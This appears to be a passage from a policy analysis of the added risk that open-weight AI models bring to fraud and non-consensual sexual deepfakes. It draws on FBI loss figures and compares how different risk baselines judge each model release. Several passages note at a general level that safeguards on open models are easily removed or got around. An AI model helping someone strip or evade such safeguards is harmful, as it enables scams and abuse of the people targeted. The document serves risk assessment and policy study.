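The FBI published its first figures on AI-related fraud in April 2026. People filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025 and reported losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts the total for all complaints at 1,008,597, with losses of $20.877 billion, so those that mentioned AI accounted for about 4% of the losses. AARP reported that older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million.

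Cloned voices account for little of the AI-related losses, as far as the figures can show. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of these losses to investment scams, and just over $5 million to calls in which scammers used a cloned voice to pose as a relative in distress. The second figure is less than 1% of the total.

The true losses may be much larger. The FBI counted complaints that referred to AI, so it would have missed a mother who never learned that her son's voice was cloned. The bureau said that its figures might be too low. Bengio and colleagues add that embarrassment keeps some victims from reporting. The count may also include scams by human impostors that victims wrongly blamed on AI.

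Surveys suggest that the problem is far more common. Puri describes voice-cloning fraud as affecting about 25% of Americans, but that figure comes from a survey by the security company McAfee, which counted people who only knew somebody who had experienced an AI voice scam.

Neither the FBI's totals nor the survey shows whether criminals used open or closed models. They also do not measure the marginal risk of AI in general. Someone who lost money to a scam with a fake celebrity video might have lost it to the same scam without the video, but the whole loss in the complaint would still count as AI-related.

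### Why sexual deepfakes came out differently

Kapoor and co-authors reached a much firmer conclusion about NCII, one of the two cases they took through all six steps. The problem was older than open models. People had long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent, and a face-swapping bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models made things worse in three ways:

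- A user can fine-tune an open model to produce sexual images of a specific person.
- Once someone has shared a tuned model, people without editing skills can use it far more easily than Photoshop.
- Developers of closed image models can block such requests, but users of open models can easily get around the safeguards.

The authors could also cite documented cases of harm, which they could not do for automated vulnerability detection. NTIA agreed that open models add risk beyond that from closed models and older technology, and said that most AI-generated NCII comes from open models. It acknowledged that closed models can fail too, since people used one to make the sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

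The conclusion about open image models doesn't carry over directly to voice cloning, although both can copy a specific person. Closed image services generally try to stop people making sexual images of others, so an open image model provides something they mostly withhold. An open voice model provides an ability that commercial services already sell, often with very few checks.

A sexual deepfake can humiliate its subject even when everyone knows it is fake, whereas a victim's suspicion or a bank's check can still stop a voice scam. Kapoor and co-authors saw little hope of keeping the models that make these deepfakes out of circulation, because many run on a laptop or a phone. They recommended acting against the distribution of the images and of models tuned to make them, but warned that both could continue to spread on anonymous or encrypted platforms.

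### Fraud by video call

Kapoor and co-authors analyze non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) but not deepfake video used for fraud. The best-known case of such fraud is a reported loss of $25 million in Hong Kong in 2024. Erukude, Marella and Veluru (2026), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats*, describe a video meeting in which the victim saw convincing fakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Fang and colleagues identify the company as a British engineering firm. Neither account says whether the fraudsters used open or closed models, so the case cannot show how much open models add to the risk.

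Anyone applying the six steps would also have to account for how common this kind of fraud is without video. In business email compromise, criminals impersonate executives or suppliers to obtain payments. It caused $3 billion in losses in 2025, according to a brochure from IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Complaints mentioning AI accounted for just over $30 million of that, about 1%, according to iTnews.

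Faked voices had been part of such frauds for years. Erukude and colleagues list a loss of $243,000 at a British energy company in 2019, and one of $35 million in 2020 in which forged emails backed up a director's cloned voice. It is hard to say how much the voice contributed to the 2020 fraud, since the emails alone might have persuaded the bank manager.

NTIA thought that open models had introduced some marginal risk from political deepfakes, but that they might not make the problem substantially worse, because people could already make such fakes with closed models. The same may be true of fraudulent video calls. Companies can also defend against fakes from either kind of model by confirming every large transfer with a call to the person who requested it, using a number already on file.

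## Compared with what? Objections to measuring only added risk

Five months after the paper came out, NTIA, a US government agency, took the same approach in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments. NTIA assessed the marginal risks of open models, meaning the risks beyond those of closed models and other existing technologies. It had asked about both comparisons shortly before the paper appeared, so it may not have taken the idea from Kapoor and his co-authors.

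NTIA's baseline also included models too small to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Some open speech models have fewer than 10 million. On a strict reading, a small open voice-cloning model would be part of the baseline, so none of its harm would count as added risk.

NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks by supporting research and measuring how long abilities take to spread from leading closed models to open ones, and to stay ready to restrict access if the danger grew. The lag between closed and open models could give officials some warning, though only a few months if other abilities spread as quickly as those for cyber tasks.

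Much of the later criticism of marginal risk is about company safety policies or catastrophes such as biological attacks, and only some of it also applies to fraud.

### Two baselines for one voice model

AI developers also use marginal risk to decide what to build and release. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies use inconsistent baselines to assess new models. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

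Suppose a developer releases an open model that can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. In this invented example, human impostors posing as relatives steal $10 million a year, existing cloning tools raise that to $16 million, and the new model raises it to $16.2 million:

- Against the pre-AI baseline, the increase is $16.2 million − $10 million = $6.2 million, or 62%.
- Against the post-AI baseline, the increase is $16.2 million − $16 million = $0.2 million, or about 1%.

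Both sums are correct. A bank deciding how much to spend on fraud checks needs the first, because it has to deal with cloned voices whatever their source. A government deciding whether to keep this one model off the internet needs the second, because the older tools would remain. Either sum can mislead when quoted alone, since a developer can use the second to call the model harmless and an opponent can use the first to blame it for losses that other tools caused.

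Choosing a fixed baseline date doesn't remove the difficulty. The year 2023 may work as a pre-AI baseline for some uses of language models, but criminals were committing fraud with faked voices by 2019, so a 2023 baseline for voice fraud would already include much of the problem.

Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that the baseline is often unclear, but they still think marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger, as it does with fraud. They want analysts to state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The same applies to scams. Based on the FBI's figures for 2025, a 5% rise in reported losses would be about $32 million for AI-related investment fraud, but about $250,000 for scams that clone the voices of relatives in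 distress.

Kapoor and co-authors can also reply that they named two baselines and asked analysts to state their assumptions, so anyone who follows their method has to disclose which baseline they chose. Companies have not agreed on a baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found developers comparing new models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

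### Twenty increases of 3%

A baseline that moves with each new release can also hide a growing danger. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look safe next to those already available while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "boiling frog" dynamic, after the frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating.

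Suppose a kind of fraud costs $100 million a year, and each of twenty releases adds 3% to the risk left by the one before:

$100 million × 1.03²⁰ ≈ $181 million

The risk has risen by about 81%. An analyst who rejects any release that adds more than 5% to current losses would approve all twenty, while one who allows a total increase of 25% over the original $100 million would stop at the eighth.

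Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, apply this argument to open models. They accept that comparing a new model with others can be useful, but they call it "a slippery slope" to make an open release depend on a comparison with the previous one. Because nobody can withdraw an open model, every mistaken release becomes part of the baseline for the next decision, whereas a company can bring the baseline back down by withdrawing a closed model that proves too dangerous.

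Neither of the baselines Kapoor and co-authors propose would measure the twentieth open model against the nineteenth. But the objection still partly applies to their approach, because closed models keep improving. An open model that would have added a lot of risk beyond that of the closed models of 2024 may add little beyond that of the closed models of 2026. Analysts could see the accumulated increase by also comparing the open model with older technology, as long as they keep the date of that technology fixed.

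The sum also assumes that every release gives criminals something new, which is doubtful for phishing. A scammer who already has a free model that writes convincing emails gains little from nineteen others that write equally well. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which another poorly guarded model would leave the risk of misuse unchanged:

- Criminals already know about an equally capable model with weak safeguards.
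- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

Phishing may nearly meet these conditions, although Williams and colleagues note that moving from a closed model to an open one can take considerable effort. Automated voice scams are more likely to fail the last condition. The automated caller that Puri described combines three models. If criminals have two good models and a poor third, replacing the third with a better one could make the scam work, even if the replacement looked unremarkable when tested alone.

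An increase of 3% would be very hard to detect in crime figures when the number of recorded phishing attacks can quadruple in five years. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a stricter threshold. For fraud, that would mean tracking losses from a fixed starting year. The year of the FBI's first count of AI-related complaints could be that starting point, though only for AI as a whole.

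### When everyone else is careless too

Another objection is moral. If it is wrong to expose people to a serious danger, "others already do it" is a poor excuse.

Consumer Reports found that four voice-cloning services asked for little more than a ticked box to confirm consent. If only one of them introduced a strict check, fraudsters could use the other three, so each service's lax check adds almost nothing to the total risk by itself. But if all four introduced strict checks, fraudsters would lose an easy way to clone a voice. Measuring the added risk of each service separately would therefore miss the risk they add together.

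Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its contribution, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues also doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

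Williams and colleagues mainly criticise the safety policies of AI companies. They found in October 2025 that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to risk relative to their competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know enough about each other's models to make such judgements. They also fear that the least responsible company will set the standard for all.

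The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies just named, gives the industry's side in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. It acknowledges that small increases in risk can add up, which it calls "risk creep", but argues that a fixed standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others carry on with weaker safeguards. This argument has some merit, since a burdensome precaution that protects nobody is hard to defend. But it supports a rule that binds every company better than it supports letting each one relax its safeguards in turn.

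The Forum's members wrote these policies for extreme risks, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems acting outside human control. Ordinary fraud is not among them, so the criticism of the policies applies to scams only by analogy. The analogy is close for companies that sell voice cloning, because each can argue that it adds little risk when its competitors also rely on tick boxes.

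Kapoor and co-authors asked what open release changes, not who deserves blame. A government that wants to know whether a restriction would reduce fraud has to ask what criminals would use instead. But the reasoning can become circular. Kapoor and co-authors rate the added risk of open models lower partly because closed models' safeguards fail, while Microsoft's policy compares its new models with the open models already available. Open developers can then cite weak safeguards on closed models, closed developers can cite open models, and neither group has a reason to improve. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in counting models that competitors have not yet released, since each company might act recklessly if it expects the others to.

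### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Most of the studies that Kapoor and co-authors graded were incomplete, but governments have to choose a policy while the evidence is missing. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arise only after somebody had built or released the dangerous models. By then it would be too late to take back an open model's weights.

Raman and colleagues would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. They also want a margin of safety, especially for open weights, and suggest setting the limit perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. They had severe harms in mind, and the suggestion makes most sense for rare skills such as weapon-making. For phishing, that limit would rule out almost any capable language model, because AI-written emails had already matched the human experts' email in a 2024 experiment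 by Heiding and colleagues.

Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues argue that restrictions would also do harm, by burdening open developers and leaving hospitals and banks with fewer models to run privately. If scammers moved to closed services, society would take on these burdens and get little protection in return. Kapoor and his colleagues therefore want evidence of added risk before governments impose restrictions.

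The disagreement depends largely on how bad the first observed harm is likely to be. With a biological weapon, it could be an epidemic. Fraud usually causes many separate losses, and banks, telephone companies and police can respond as complaints come in. Waiting for evidence is therefore easier to defend for scams, although people lose money in the meantime.

Waiting for evidence works only if it eventually comes, and for open models it may not. Criminals can run these models unobserved, so even years without proof that they prefer open models would be only weak evidence that they don't. Experiments could provide some of the missing evidence. For example, researchers could run the same automated phone scam with an open and a closed model and compare the success rates, the costs and the number of attempts the closed service blocked.

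Past releases also limit what a restriction could achieve. Scammers can keep the open models they have already downloaded, which probably write well enough for most phishing, so holding back the next language model would not take that ability away. The case for caution is stronger when a model offers something new, such as live video imitation that existing tools cannot match.

### Open weights in the 2026 international report

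Bengio and colleagues take a middle position in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They describe marginal risk as "one approach" to judging open releases and repeat the warning that small increases in risk can compound. They say the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

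They consider safeguards much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones, though many users lack the skill or motive to do it. Hosting sites can take down a harmful model, which deters many casual users but not a determined one who has a copy. The report advises developers to test how dangerous a model is both as released and after someone has deliberately removed its safeguards.

The report's most promising technical defence, removing harmful material from a model's training data, offers little help against phishing. It can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, and could keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen. But phishing messages resemble friendly emails, which a developer can't filter out without making the model useless for ordinary correspondence.

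*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open models as a shared international concern because released weights cross borders. It calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation, since prevention alone may fail.

Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights, which they can't undo. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company offered it as an online service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If a developer watches for scams during the online stage, it can learn something about how criminals would use the model while it can still close their accounts.
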